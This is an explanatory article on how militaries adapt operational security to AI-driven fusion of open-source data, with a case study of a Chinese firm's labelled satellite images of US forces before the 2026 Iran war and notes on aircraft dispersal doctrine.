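# How militaries adapt operational security when AI can combine open-source signals

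## Operational security and how software combines public data

Operational security, or OPSEC, is the practice of working out what an opponent could learn from one's own observable activity, then hiding or disguising that activity. It addresses clues that ordinary secrecy leaves exposed. A government can lock a war plan in a safe, but preparing to carry it out involves fuel trucks and cargo flights that move in plain view. For most of the twentieth century, only a state with agents, reconnaissance aircraft or its own satellites could collect many of these clues.

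Open-source intelligence is intelligence made from public or commercially available information. Companies sell satellite images and phone locations, websites display the tracks of ships and aircraft, and soldiers and their families post photographs. Human analysts can't examine all of this material, but image-recognition software and language models can now process much of it. This makes large-scale fusion practical, which means combining evidence from several kinds of source into one estimate of what is where. A force that wants to stay hidden must consider what the sources show together as well as what each shows alone.

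### The operational security cycle

The American military coined the term "OPSEC" during the Vietnam War. According to *Understanding OPSEC* (2023), a bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the military had realised that the enemy was piecing together innocuous, unprotected information to learn about operations in advance. Much of this information came from predictable behaviour and poor communications discipline.

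The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations Security* (2016), a doctrine manual for joint forces, divides the process into five steps. Suppose an air force wants to move a squadron of refuelling aircraft to a foreign base without being noticed. Its planners first identify the critical information, which is what an opponent would need to know to interfere. In this case, that is the base, the date and the number of aircraft. Second, they analyse the threat by finding out who wants those facts and how they collect information. Third, they analyse vulnerabilities. The manual counts something as a vulnerability only if the opponent can collect the information, analyse it correctly and act on it in time, so a photograph that surfaces a week after the squadron has gone home is not a vulnerability.

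The fourth step is to assess the risk and choose countermeasures whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. A second NCSC bulletin gives a rule of thumb: risk = threat × vulnerability × impact. Because the terms are multiplied, a leak that no adversary can exploit carries little risk, even if it is embarrassing. In the last step, the command applies the countermeasures. The cycle then repeats, because both the operation and the opponent will have changed.

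The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that denying all information about an operation is seldom realistic, and that a countermeasure can itself be a clue. If a base drastically changes its procedures the week before an operation, an observer may infer from the change alone that something is about to start. The Joint Chiefs call a difference between usual and current behaviour a contrast, and rate contrasts as the most reliable means of detection. Much of what software does with satellite images amounts to finding contrasts automatically.

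Combining public data undermines the first step of the operational security cycle, in which somebody judges whether an individual fact is critical. GAO's *Information Environment* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes an imagined case involving an aircraft carrier. A news article announces the deployment and mentions that the ship has new commercial Wi-Fi. A press release confirms its port visits. Tracking websites list coordinates, relatives post about seeing their sailors in port, and the carrier's public affairs team publishes promotions and the make-up of squadrons in a private social media group. Although no single item looks sensitive, together they let an outsider project the ship's route well enough to send drones against it or sabotage it at the dock. GAO investigators found real tracking data and family groups of this kind, and Pentagon officials agreed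 that the scenario was plausible.

Fifty individually harmless releases form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a press officer clearing the fifty-first cannot check it against all of them. An opponent's software can at least search for the revealing combinations. Checking is also harder because public affairs staff decide what to publish, while an OPSEC manager would know how to reduce the risk from combining releases. GAO found that the Pentagon's instruction on official social media does not mention the office that oversees OPSEC policy.

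In terms of the three-part test for a vulnerability, AI makes it easier for opponents to analyse what they collect. They could already collect a great deal, but most lacked the people to analyse it correctly and in time.

### What each source shows and misses

The best optical satellites can photograph aircraft from orbit clearly enough to distinguish one type from another. They fail in darkness and under cloud or smoke. Armed forces have often used bad weather to hide their movements, as an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, points out. A satellite also observes a place only when it passes over, so it misses a unit that arrives and leaves within the revisit time, the interval between two observations of the same place. Commercial images can still provide strategic warning. CSIS's *Responding to OSINT*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank, recalls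 that the American companies Maxar and Planet Labs photographed Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border before the full-scale invasion.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites can make images at night and through cloud because they send out radar pulses and measure the energy that comes back. Metal reflects radar strongly, so ships stand out against the sea. Ukraine bought continuous access to images from ICEYE, a Finnish radar satellite company, and CSIS credits the data with locating more than 7,000 Russian military sites and troop positions within months.

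Radar images are hard to read. In *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, a review from China's National University of Defense Technology, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a grainy noise called speckle, a viewing geometry unlike a camera's, and echoes that several different shapes could have produced. An object's brightness in the image depends on how it scatters radar, which may have little to do with how it looks. Software trained on ordinary overhead photographs can therefore misread radar images, and software trained on one radar sensor or region often does worse on another.

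Ships and aircraft use transponders to broadcast their positions for safety and traffic control, ships through a system called AIS and aircraft through ADS-B. Anyone with a receiver or a subscription can follow these broadcasts. According to CSIS, the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, used AIS data in a campaign that hit roughly 50 merchant vessels between November 2023 and June 2024. Switching off a ship's transponder helps less than one would expect, because merchant ships keep to efficient routes and an attacker can extrapolate from their earlier tracks. Radar satellites can also detect a ship that has stopped broadcasting, though radar does not reveal its name.

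Social media adds what people on the ground notice or inadvertently reveal. Molfar, a Ukrainian investigations company, tracks Russian units by searching for posts that reveal where their soldiers are. In 2011, one military enthusiast's posts revealed details of American air operations in Libya, according to a Defense Intelligence Agency report cited by GAO. Posts often arrive late or with the wrong location attached. They also copy one another, which matters for the calculations below.

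Phone apps, fitness trackers and advertising technology record locations, and data brokers compile and resell personal data. A location record shows where a device is, but does not directly show who is carrying it. If all the troops in a barracks leave their phones in lockers when they go out, the location data will look much as it would if they were still there.

Buyers can also get radio evidence from companies such as HawkEye 360, an American firm that detects radio signals from orbit. Jamming that hides a unit from one sensor can reveal its location to another, and CSIS reports that Ukraine has targeted Russian forces by tracking their jamming.

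### From collection to a written assessment

A fusion system has to turn these sources into one picture, and the work falls into six stages.

The first step is collection, which includes aligning all the data by time and location. A satellite image captures a single moment, a transponder track covers days, and a social media post may have no coordinates.

Object recognition comes next. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth explained the procedure in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* when he was director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government. People first label objects in many images and use these examples to create a model. They then run new images through it, a step engineers call inference, to get detections. A detection is typically a location, a category such as "truck" and a confidence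 score. The operator chooses the score at which the system raises an alert. A low threshold catches more real trucks but also produces more false alarms, such as garden sheds labelled as trucks. Camouflage painters try to disrupt this stage with patterns meant to confuse the detector.

Change detection is a simpler task. The software compares new images of a place with an established baseline and flags deviations, such as fresh earthworks or an unusual number of vehicles at a depot, without having to identify them. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, describes Chinese systems that monitor the South China Sea this way. They combine satellite images, AIS data and coastal sensors, learn the normal pattern of traffic, and flag loitering or new construction. Pierson judges that their advantage comes from persistence, since they can give earlier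 warning without classifying every vessel correctly.

The fourth stage is matching, or deciding which observations from different sources concern the same object. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera tracker that measures one at 38. These could be two vehicles, or one vehicle measured at slightly different moments and angles. Older systems need hand-written rules for every pair of sensors, and when sources conflict, they probably display the reading with the highest confidence. A language model can in principle reason about the conflict, and it can take in material with no fixed format, such as a patrol report that mentions "a small convoy".

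In the fifth stage, a sharper sensor checks any match that remains doubtful. Analysts call this tipping and cueing. In the sequence The Cipher Brief describes, radar satellites scan wide areas in any weather and detect signs such as disturbed soil near a missile field or launchers on the move. An optical satellite then images the spot to show whether the object is a launcher, a supply truck or a decoy. Software can request the second image automatically, which shortens the sequence, but the optical satellite still needs a clear sky.

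The last step is the written assessment. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to turn detected changes into sentences an analyst could use. The researchers started with an American intelligence research dataset of construction sites, annotated with each site's type and stage of building. They matched it to 21,837 image clips from Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme whose images are free, and turned the annotations into 65,511 questions and answers about single images and roughly 2.3 million comparisons between two dates. The aim is a model that can take several dated images and write, for example, that a completed building "is likely a data center".

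This is the least proven of the six stages. Ramirez and colleagues present their data and training method without final results. In their earlier work on radar images of military vehicles, a similar model sometimes hallucinated, making fluent statements that nothing in the image supported. Satellite observations of a site are also sparse and irregular, so the model has to infer what happened between them. Davidovic considers it unclear how far militaries have got with language-model agents for fusion, and knows of no public evidence that Lattice, a well-known command system from the American defence company Anduril, has one at its core. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does, however, call for agents in battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

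Pierson and Davidovic disagree about what the human should do at the end of such a pipeline. Pierson wants machines to make the first pass by default and people to keep the judgement. Davidovic argues that this division does not hold once an agent chooses which sensors to task and how to interpret conflicting reports, because the agent has then made much of the judgement before a person reads the summary. Davidovic seems to be right on the narrow question of what an analyst can check, since an analyst reading a summary that leaves out the discarded evidence cannot tell if three of its sources were really one.

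### How much a combination of cues is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on that last problem. It is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue if a unit is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if no unit is there. A ratio of 10 means the cue turns up ten times as often at occupied sites as at empty ones. When several cues are independent, their ratios multiply.

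Suppose an analyst gives a wooded site a 1% chance of hosting a missile unit, or odds of 1 to 99. The analyst then receives three cues: a radar image showing fresh vehicle tracks (likelihood ratio 10), a local resident's post about military traffic (5), and a news report naming the place (4).

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Radar image | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
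| Radar image and post | 50 to 99 | about 34% |
| Radar image, post and news story | 200 to 99 | about 67% |

None of the cues would justify much on its own, and the three together make the unit more likely than not.

Suppose instead that the resident never saw any trucks but had found the radar image online, and that the reporter had read the resident's post. Given the radar image, the second and third cues would be equally likely whether or not a unit was there, so their likelihood ratios are 1 and the probability stays at about 9%. A system that multiplied all three ratios as if the cues were independent would wrongly put the probability at 67%. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine holds that an opponent's model becomes more likely to match the real force as analysts add information to it, but this is true only if the information is new. Planting false evidence in several places at once exploits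 the same mistake of counting related reports as independent.

A commander can also use the rule to decide which traces to hide, since hiding just one can help a lot. Removing only the news story lowers the opponent's estimate from 67% to 34%, and removing only the radar cue lowers it to about 17%. The prior matters just as much. If the site were a known garrison with a 20% prior, the same three cues would raise the estimate to 98%. Fusion works best on places that an opponent already suspects, so a unit that moves somewhere unexpected benefits from the low prior even if it leaves just as many traces.

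When real targets are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even if the detector is fairly accurate. For example, a detector might scan 100,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. With 90% recall, it finds 90 of the targets and misses 10. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless objects. Only about 8% of its 1,089 alerts are real. To get even one real target for every false one, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09%.

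A second sensor can remove most of the false alerts. If an optical satellite checks all 1,089 alerts, with the same error rates as the first detector and unrelated errors, about 81 real targets and 10 false ones remain. The share of real targets rises from 8% to roughly 89%, but the check requires 1,089 extra images and misses nine more targets. This improvement depends on the errors being unrelated. A good decoy, with the right outline for the camera and enough metal for the radar, fools both sensors, so the second check wrongly confirms the first detection.

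### Accuracy and use in 2026

The 90% and 1% in that example are illustrative. Real figures for military systems are hard to find. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency's software distinguishes objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", which doesn't specify either error rate. Pierson calls the technology mature and describes models that outperform human-only workflows, also without giving numbers.

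Automatic target recognition has improved. According to Pierson, weather, lighting or terrain could easily disrupt it in the 1980s and 1990s. The turning point for the United States was Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find vehicles and other objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The accuracy required still depends on the purpose. To follow a build-up, it is often enough to know that an object is a tank. Choosing a target may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian-made tanks, and the model then needs detailed labels that go out of date as the opponent modifies or disguises its equipment.

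Caution about accuracy seems most justified for radar. Chen and colleagues reviewed 115 models relevant to radar images, 75 purely visual and 40 that also handle language. Among the models that handle language, those built specially for radar did not clearly outperform those trained on a mixture of satellite images. The reviewers attribute this largely to the scarcity of labelled public radar data. They also judge that nobody has sufficiently tested how reliably the specialised models count objects, locate them precisely or recognise exact types. Those tasks matter for estimating a unit's strength when cloud covers it. Armed forces may hold better data than the public has, so the review is weaker evidence about classified systems.

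Uncertainty about accuracy has not held back adoption. MeriTalk (2025), a government technology news site, reported that Whitworth spoke of sifting millions of automated detections a day. At that volume, even a very small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The trade publication Breaking Defense (2025) quotes him as saying that one targeting cell used Maven in an exercise to cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes. This is the agency head's own account of a single exercise, and it covers only speed. Breaking Defense reported a few weeks later that he had told an audience the agency now labels products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) when they go out without any human involvement.

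By 2026 the software had become routine equipment. The Pentagon's AI chief says Palantir's Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Pentagon has decided to make Maven a program of record, an established programme in its budget (GovCon Wire, *Pentagon to Designate Palantir Maven AI as Program of Record*, citing Reuters). An NGA official says 85 to 90 percent of the contracts awarded so far under Luno, the agency's scheme for buying unclassified commercial analysis, use some form of AI (Defense Daily, *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*). In July 2026 the agency sought commercial AI to detect changes worldwide (Vance 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*).

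All this can be true even if, as Pierson complains, American analysts still mostly scan images by hand. An agency can buy the software and produce millions of detections while its analysts, who answer personally for their conclusions, still check the images themselves. Pierson is arguing for faster adoption and so has reason to stress the gap, just as officials have reason to stress success. The obstacles Pierson describes are mostly institutional. Classification rules keep developers away from the images they need, and approval procedures prevent models from being retrained when they should be.

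Other countries also use automated detection. According to Pierson, Israel relies on it to keep up with the pace of its operations, and China has spread it through many levels of its forces, even where individual systems are less sophisticated than American ones. *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery* (Adamowski, 2026) reported in November that Poland's military had bought software from SATIM, a Polish firm that specialises in radar, to analyse satellite images automatically. Private companies can do the same kind of analysis, as the Chinese company MizarVision did with the American build-up before the 2026 Iran war.

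## MizarVision and the American build-up before the Iran war

MizarVision is a company in Hangzhou, China, that uses AI to find and label military equipment in satellite images. It has no satellites of its own. In February 2026, while the United States was gathering forces for an attack on Iran, the company posted labelled images of American aircraft, air defences and ships on X and on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The labels often gave the type and number. The United States and Israel began the war, which the Americans call Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones, some of them aimed at bases that the company had labelled.

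Some news outlets then reported that a Chinese AI company was helping Iran choose targets. The company's labels on aircraft at known bases seem to have been mostly right, but it is much less certain that Iran used them, and they probably added little to what Iran could already see.

### What the company published

MizarVision says it started in March 2021. It is not part of the Chinese military, but it holds a certificate that the military requires of its suppliers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a reprinted Washington Post report. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* puts its staff at fewer than 200 and dates its first large batch of images to about 20 February. The aviation publication FlightGlobal found that the company had joined X only in January and first posted there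 on 24 February. FlightGlobal describes these posts from the following days:

| Date | Place or ship | What the company showed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | USS Gerald R. Ford, after leaving Crete | Fighters and radar aircraft on the carrier's deck |
| 26 February | USS Abraham Lincoln, off Oman | The carrier apparently meeting a supply ship |
| 26 February | Diego Garcia, Indian Ocean | F-16 fighters, tankers and heavy transport aircraft |
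| 27 February | Ovda air base, Israel | Eleven F-22 stealth fighters, seven parked and four on the runway |
| 28 February | Al-Udeid air base, Qatar | The positions of Patriot air defence batteries |
| 28 February | Arabian Sea | The track of a patrol aircraft flying towards the Lincoln |

In the same week, the company labelled seven E-3s at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The E-3 is a large radar aircraft that directs air battles, and the United States has few of them. The company kept posting after the war began. According to an opinion piece in Asia Times, these later posts covered damage at al-Udeid, the movement of a THAAD missile defence battery in Jordan, and tankers at bases in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

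The build-up was public knowledge. President Trump had announced on 28 January that a "massive armada" was on its way to Iran, and *U.S. Armada*, a guide from the European Broadcasting Union, showed readers how to track the deployment with public data. MizarVision added detail, such as the number and type of aircraft at each base.

Most of the posts were labelled photographs, but some combined data from different sources. The patrol aircraft in the last row of the table, for example, was a P-8A that the company followed from Bahrain with flight-tracking software. The company described it as "suspected" of protecting the Lincoln. Observers already knew that the Lincoln was operating in that area, so the track only supported a known location.

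A more ambitious MizarVision report tried to track bombers through their tankers. Bombers rarely broadcast their positions on a mission, but the tankers that refuel them often do. Wang's *How a Chinese company said it used AI to track US bomber movements* describes how the company collected the ADS-B signals of KC-135 and KC-46 tankers and tried to match them with known or suspected bomber flights and with strikes on Iranian targets. Tankers also refuel fighters, so a tanker circling over the sea does not by itself reveal a bomber. The matching is much easier after the strikes, when the analyst knows which places the bombers must have reached. Wang adds that it was unclear what part AI played in the tracking.

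### Where the images came from

MizarVision does not name the sources of its images. Many people first assumed that Chinese satellites had taken them, and Dennis Wilder, a former senior American intelligence official, asked publicly what Beijing hoped to gain by letting the company publish them.

The best-known rebuttal came from Hu Bo, who directs a Peking University research group that tracks American forces in the South China Sea. He told the newsletter Pekingnology that he was "100% sure" the images came from American and European satellites. An analyst can check such a claim by estimating the satellite's position from the time of the picture and the geometry of what it shows, then using public orbit data, which exists for many satellites, to look up which one was there. Hu also thought the images were too sharp to have come from China's commercial satellites. MizarVision told the South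 China Morning Post that it used both Western and Chinese suppliers, but declined to say which had supplied any particular picture.

The Western suppliers deny involvement. The American company Vantor, formerly Maxar, says it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet Labs says it has verified that the wartime images did not come from its satellites and that MizarVision is not a client. The US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China (2026) was therefore left with Airbus, the European aerospace company, as its main suspect. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 13 April, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said it was highly likely that Airbus had provided the images.

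Moolenaar relied on a simulation of four Airbus satellites over 48 hours. It tested when a satellite was in position to see Prince Sultan Air Base, when its camera could point that way, and when there was enough daylight. At least one satellite met all three conditions for roughly ten hours each day. This shows that Airbus could have taken the picture, but not that it did, because conditions met for so much of the day are weak evidence, and the committee reports no similar simulation for other companies' satellites. Moolenaar also argues by elimination, which depends on the denials of Airbus's competitors, and from a chain of business links. Airbus runs a joint venture with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2021 that institute sold data services to Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese satellite operator that, according to the letter, supplies MizarVision with images.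 The letter doesn't show that any Airbus picture reached MizarVision this way. Images are also sold through resellers, so an operator might not know who ends up with them. Airbus said the letter contained "many inaccuracies".

Not everyone accepts that the material was Western. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Washington Post he understood that MizarVision bought many images from operators such as Jilin-1, the large constellation that Chang Guang runs. Moolenaar names the same supplier in his letter, although he also argues that Chinese satellites were unlikely to have taken the image of Prince Sultan. These claims are compatible with each other and with what MizarVision said if Hu was right about the pictures that spread in February and Fedasiuk was right about the company's purchases in general.

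### Accuracy, and the recording of the B-2 crews

MizarVision's labels are most believable for aircraft parked on a concrete apron. These are the easiest to identify because they are large, stand in the open and have outlines that differ by type. Aris (2026), in *China's high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance*, reports that the trade magazine Aviation Week confirmed the picture of Prince Sultan, which showed more than a dozen American aircraft. Several news outlets reported 11 F-22s at Ovda, but they took the number from MizarVision's own image, so their reports don't independently confirm it.

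The positions of ships and bombers are harder to check. The Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by To Vima, could not independently verify MizarVision's claims. The company also chooses what to post and has reason to leave out its failures. Before relying on the software, an officer would need to know what share of targets it finds and how often it raises false alarms, and neither can be calculated from published successes alone.

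Even a correct label goes out of date. The company's count of aircraft at Ovda was correct when the satellite passed, but four of them were already on the runway. Someone in China's private defence industry who knew the platform told the Washington Post that it had no real-time access to American imaging sources. The delay matters much more for a fighter about to take off than for a Patriot battery that stays in place for a week.

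Jing'an Technology, another Hangzhou company, made bolder claims on less evidence. In early March it released what it said was a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers during the opening strikes. "In the eyes of AI, there is no absolute 'stealth'," it wrote. It later deleted the recording. American officials and former intelligence analysts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer doubted that Chinese companies could penetrate the communications of stealth aircraft.

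Even a genuine recording would prove little about stealth, which weakens an aircraft's radar echo but does not hide its radio transmissions. Either the crews would have had to talk on an open channel, which is a failure of emission control, or someone would have had to break their encryption, and a company able to do that would have good reason to keep it secret.

Jing'an also said that between late January and early February it had cross-checked ship and flight data, followed more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft, and recorded more than 100,000 movements. It is unclear what Jing'an counted as a movement. If it meant position reports, the figure is small, because a ship under way with AIS switched on sends one every few seconds. A handful of ships would produce 100,000 reports in a few days.

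### Whether Iran used the labels

The claim that Iran used MizarVision's data comes mainly from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). *China's AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns* (Khomenko) relays an ABC News report of 5 April that DIA officials believed Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using the data to improve its targeting. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* adds that automatic labels let operators identify bases and equipment in minutes instead of hours. Both articles rest on the same ABC report, so they count as one piece of evidence. The claim still deserves some weight because the DIA may hold intercepted messages or other secret material.

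Reporters who looked into the question themselves were more cautious. FlightGlobal said it was unclear whether Iran had used the images. The Wall Street Journal could not determine whether or how Iran was using Chinese imagery. An Asia Times article describes the posts as a turning point for military secrecy but says public evidence does not settle whether they informed Iranian strikes. The Washington Post reported that American officials were divided over whether the companies' public tools were a real threat.

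In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 8 May, the U.S. Department of State announced sanctions on three Chinese companies and made a different accusation against each. It said that The Earth Eye "provided satellite imagery to Iran", that Chang Guang collected images of American and allied facilities to support Iranian requests, and that MizarVision "published open-source images detailing U.S. military activity". The legal basis for sanctioning MizarVision is that it gave Iran assistance related to arms, but the only act the fact sheet describes is publishing images that anyone with an internet connection could see.

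The strongest official claim of use came later, in the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 24 August. It accused an Iranian company, Dadenegar, of supporting the military's targeting and damage assessment, partly by using commercial Chinese satellite imagery. This makes it likely that Iran used purchased Chinese images for targeting, but the fact sheet doesn't mention MizarVision or any AI labels.

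Moolenaar's letter relies on the coincidence that the company had labelled the E-3s and tankers at Prince Sultan before an Iranian strike on the base on 27 March destroyed an E-3 and damaged several tankers. Moolenaar also writes that the war began about 24 hours after the company's first posts about the base, but he cites a FlightGlobal passage about the F-22s at Ovda, which is in a different country. The relevant interval for the strike is the period of about a month between the first labels and the attack, although the company kept posting newer images of the base.

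The coincidence is weak evidence that Iran used the posts, because Prince Sultan was a large, well-known base full of valuable aircraft, and Iran would probably have attacked it anyway. Suppose the probability of an attack was 90% if Iranian officers were using the posts and 80% if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then 90/80, or 1.125, so someone applying Bayes' rule would go from 50% to 53% confidence that Iran used them. The choice of aircraft as targets adds a little evidence, because it suggests that Iran knew where on the base to aim, but Iran could have learned that from any recent, sharp image.

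### What Iran already had

By the time the war started, Iran appears to have had its own satellite that could take such images. *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes leaked Iranian military documents obtained by the Financial Times. According to the documents, the Revolutionary Guard's Aerospace Force secretly acquired the Chinese satellite TEE-01B in late 2024 and used it to guide strikes in March 2026. Chang Guang built the satellite, which was already in orbit when the Guard acquired it from The Earth Eye.

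Ifri (2026), a French research institute, says Iran used the TEE-01B satellite to choose targets and to assess damage afterwards. The satellite's official purpose was civilian, including agriculture and urban mapping. Ifri cites the Financial Times, so its account does not independently confirm the newspaper's report. Beijing called the story untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. The State Department's May sanctions on The Earth Eye and Chang Guang are consistent with the story, though the department did not mention the sale of a satellite.

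In December 2026, CNBC reported that Nvidia chips had helped train the satellite's AI to identify military targets, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases* (2026). The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) gives a more cautious account. Researchers trained a Chinese image model on 16 Nvidia A800 chips, but the available records do not establish that Iran used that model to watch American bases.

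Russia built Iran's Khayyam satellite, and The Space Review considers it highly likely that Russia also supplies Iran with images. The Washington Post reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting information. Hegseth told a reporter that adversaries were giving Iran intelligence they shouldn't, and that American forces "move things around" in response.

The firmest evidence that Iran had good images is the satellite pictures it released of more than a hundred strikes on facilities used by the United States and its partners. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Washington Post journalists laid these over older Planet Labs images and lower-resolution European ones and concluded that they were genuine. This evidence doesn't depend on leaked documents or unnamed officials. The pictures were taken after the strikes, so they show that Iran could get sharp images of the facilities but leave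 open how it chose its targets beforehand. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American vendor, and saw no obvious reason why they would need to.

Chinese media made the same point in the company's defence. Newsgd's *Does a Chinese company disclose U.S. military information?* argues that the images were already circulating and that a state like Iran could buy its own. The outlet has an obvious interest in saying so, but its claim about Iran is consistent with the American accusations. If Chang Guang took pictures on request, Iran could choose the base and the day, while MizarVision's followers could see only what the company chose to post.

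The posts could still have helped in smaller ways. A single satellite such as TEE-01B leaves gaps between passes, which images from other sources may fill. Ready-made labels also save analysts time, especially when they are tracking a dozen bases at once. The posts would have been more useful to an armed group with no satellite or imagery supplier. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, notes that by March Iran was launching less but choosing its targets more selectively, focusing on radars, tankers and communications, and infers that it had outside help. That is plausible, but it doesn't suggest that the help came from MizarVision rather than Iran's other sources.

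### Venezuela and the limits of watching

MizarVision says on its website that it tracked the American escalation "months in advance" of the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Jing'an says it followed B-52 bombers on patrol near Venezuela the previous October. These claims are believable because a fleet that gathers over months is hard to hide from commercial satellites, but they don't show that either company predicted the raid.

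Analysts told the Washington Post that the operation caught China off guard, which they took as a sign that the companies' abilities might be overstated. Wilder thought Chinese intelligence was under pressure after this failure, and that letting companies show off what they could see in the Middle East was one way to respond. Pekingnology later favored a more mundane explanation, that a start-up wanted attention and kept its sources vague because the mystery made its posts spread. No public evidence settles which explanation is right, though Pekingnology's needs fewer assumptions.

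China's surprise does not prove that the tracking failed, because a company could have located every ship correctly without knowing when, or whether, Washington would act. Trump announced the armada on 28 January and the war began 31 days later, so someone who predicted an attack each day based on the fleet's presence would have been wrong 30 times before it came.

More satellite images would not have helped much in predicting whether the United States would attack. The decision to attack leaves little for a satellite to photograph, and a government that wants its threat to be believed sends much the same ships and aircraft as one that intends to attack. A carrier is about equally likely to appear in either case, so seeing one does little to show which is planned. Changes late in a build-up can be more informative. The F-22s at Ovda may have been such a change, but they could also have been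 there to add pressure.

Planners can also use decoys to mislead observers. FlightGlobal reported that before the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, a group of B-2s flew west over the Pacific to deceive people using flight trackers, while the strike force flew east over the Atlantic.

### The sanctions and their effect

Congress reacted before the administration did. Moolenaar's committee said companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party were turning AI into "a battlefield surveillance tool against America". His letter asked Hegseth for an assurance that Airbus had stopped providing images that endangered American troops. This request concerned MizarVision's supply of images, the part of its business that Western governments can influence most. American operators were by then withholding images of the region at their government's request.

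The sanctions of 8 May block any property that the three companies have in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them. The timing was awkward because Trump travelled to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping the following week, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) points out.

There are good reasons to doubt that the sanctions changed much. China in Space expected little practical effect, partly because Chinese rules in place since 2021 allow the country to counter foreign sanctions (*U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*). In the first days after the sanctions, both MizarVision and Chang Guang carried on in public as if nothing had happened. In June, Chang Guang released pictures of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters in California and described the release as "routine satellite news" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*).

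The United States sanctioned Chang Guang in 2023 for allegedly supplying images to Wagner, the Russian mercenary company. If the State Department is right, the sanctions did not stop it from taking pictures for Iran during the 2026 war. Sanctions may hurt MizarVision more if it does depend on Western images, because sellers with American business now have a strong reason to refuse to supply it.

Other sellers use American restrictions as a selling point. Xrtech, a Dubai company that says it is a partner of the Chinese state-owned operator China Siwei, offers data from more than 130 satellites "with no export license delays". The August sanctions addressed the buying side of the trade, with measures against Dadenegar and the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command, which the State Department says obtained information about American facilities to support targeting.

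## Dispersing aircraft at Gulf bases under satellite observation

Parked aircraft are easy to find from orbit, and an air force cannot hide its runways. The US Air Force therefore spreads its aircraft over many airfields and moves them often, so that a missile aimed using an earlier satellite image hits empty concrete. It developed this doctrine, called Agile Combat Employment (ACE), mainly for a war with China. In March 2026 Iran, whose arsenal is much smaller than China's, reportedly destroyed an American E-3 radar aircraft on the ground in Saudi Arabia. Analysts disagree about whether dispersal can still protect aircraft that satellites watch this closely.

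### How Agile Combat Employment works

The Air Force decided to disperse its aircraft because it had fewer bases than before and opponents could watch the remaining ones and strike them from far away, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force strategy to protect aircraft was designed for China*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Releases First Doctrine Note on Agile Combat Employment* dates the first doctrine note on this approach to December 2021. Crews had already tried parts of it in the Gulf. In April 2021, F-15E fighters at Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates carried munitions on what U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called the first combat ferry mission of this kind.

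The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists five elements of the doctrine: posture, command and control, movement and manoeuvre, protection, and sustainment. A wing might keep its workshops at one main base and send fighters out four at a time. Planners first arrange access to smaller airfields and store fuel and weapons there. Commanders give each detachment enough authority to carry on if it loses contact. The fighters land, refuel, rearm and take off, then land at a different site after the mission. Every site needs some defence and a steady supply of fuel and parts.

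A small detachment can't bring a specialist for every job, so the U.S. Air Force trains "multi-capable airmen", who also do work outside their own trade. The Royal Australian Air Force describes an American exercise, Mosaic Tiger 26-1, in which crews had to keep aircraft flying without resupply or communications.

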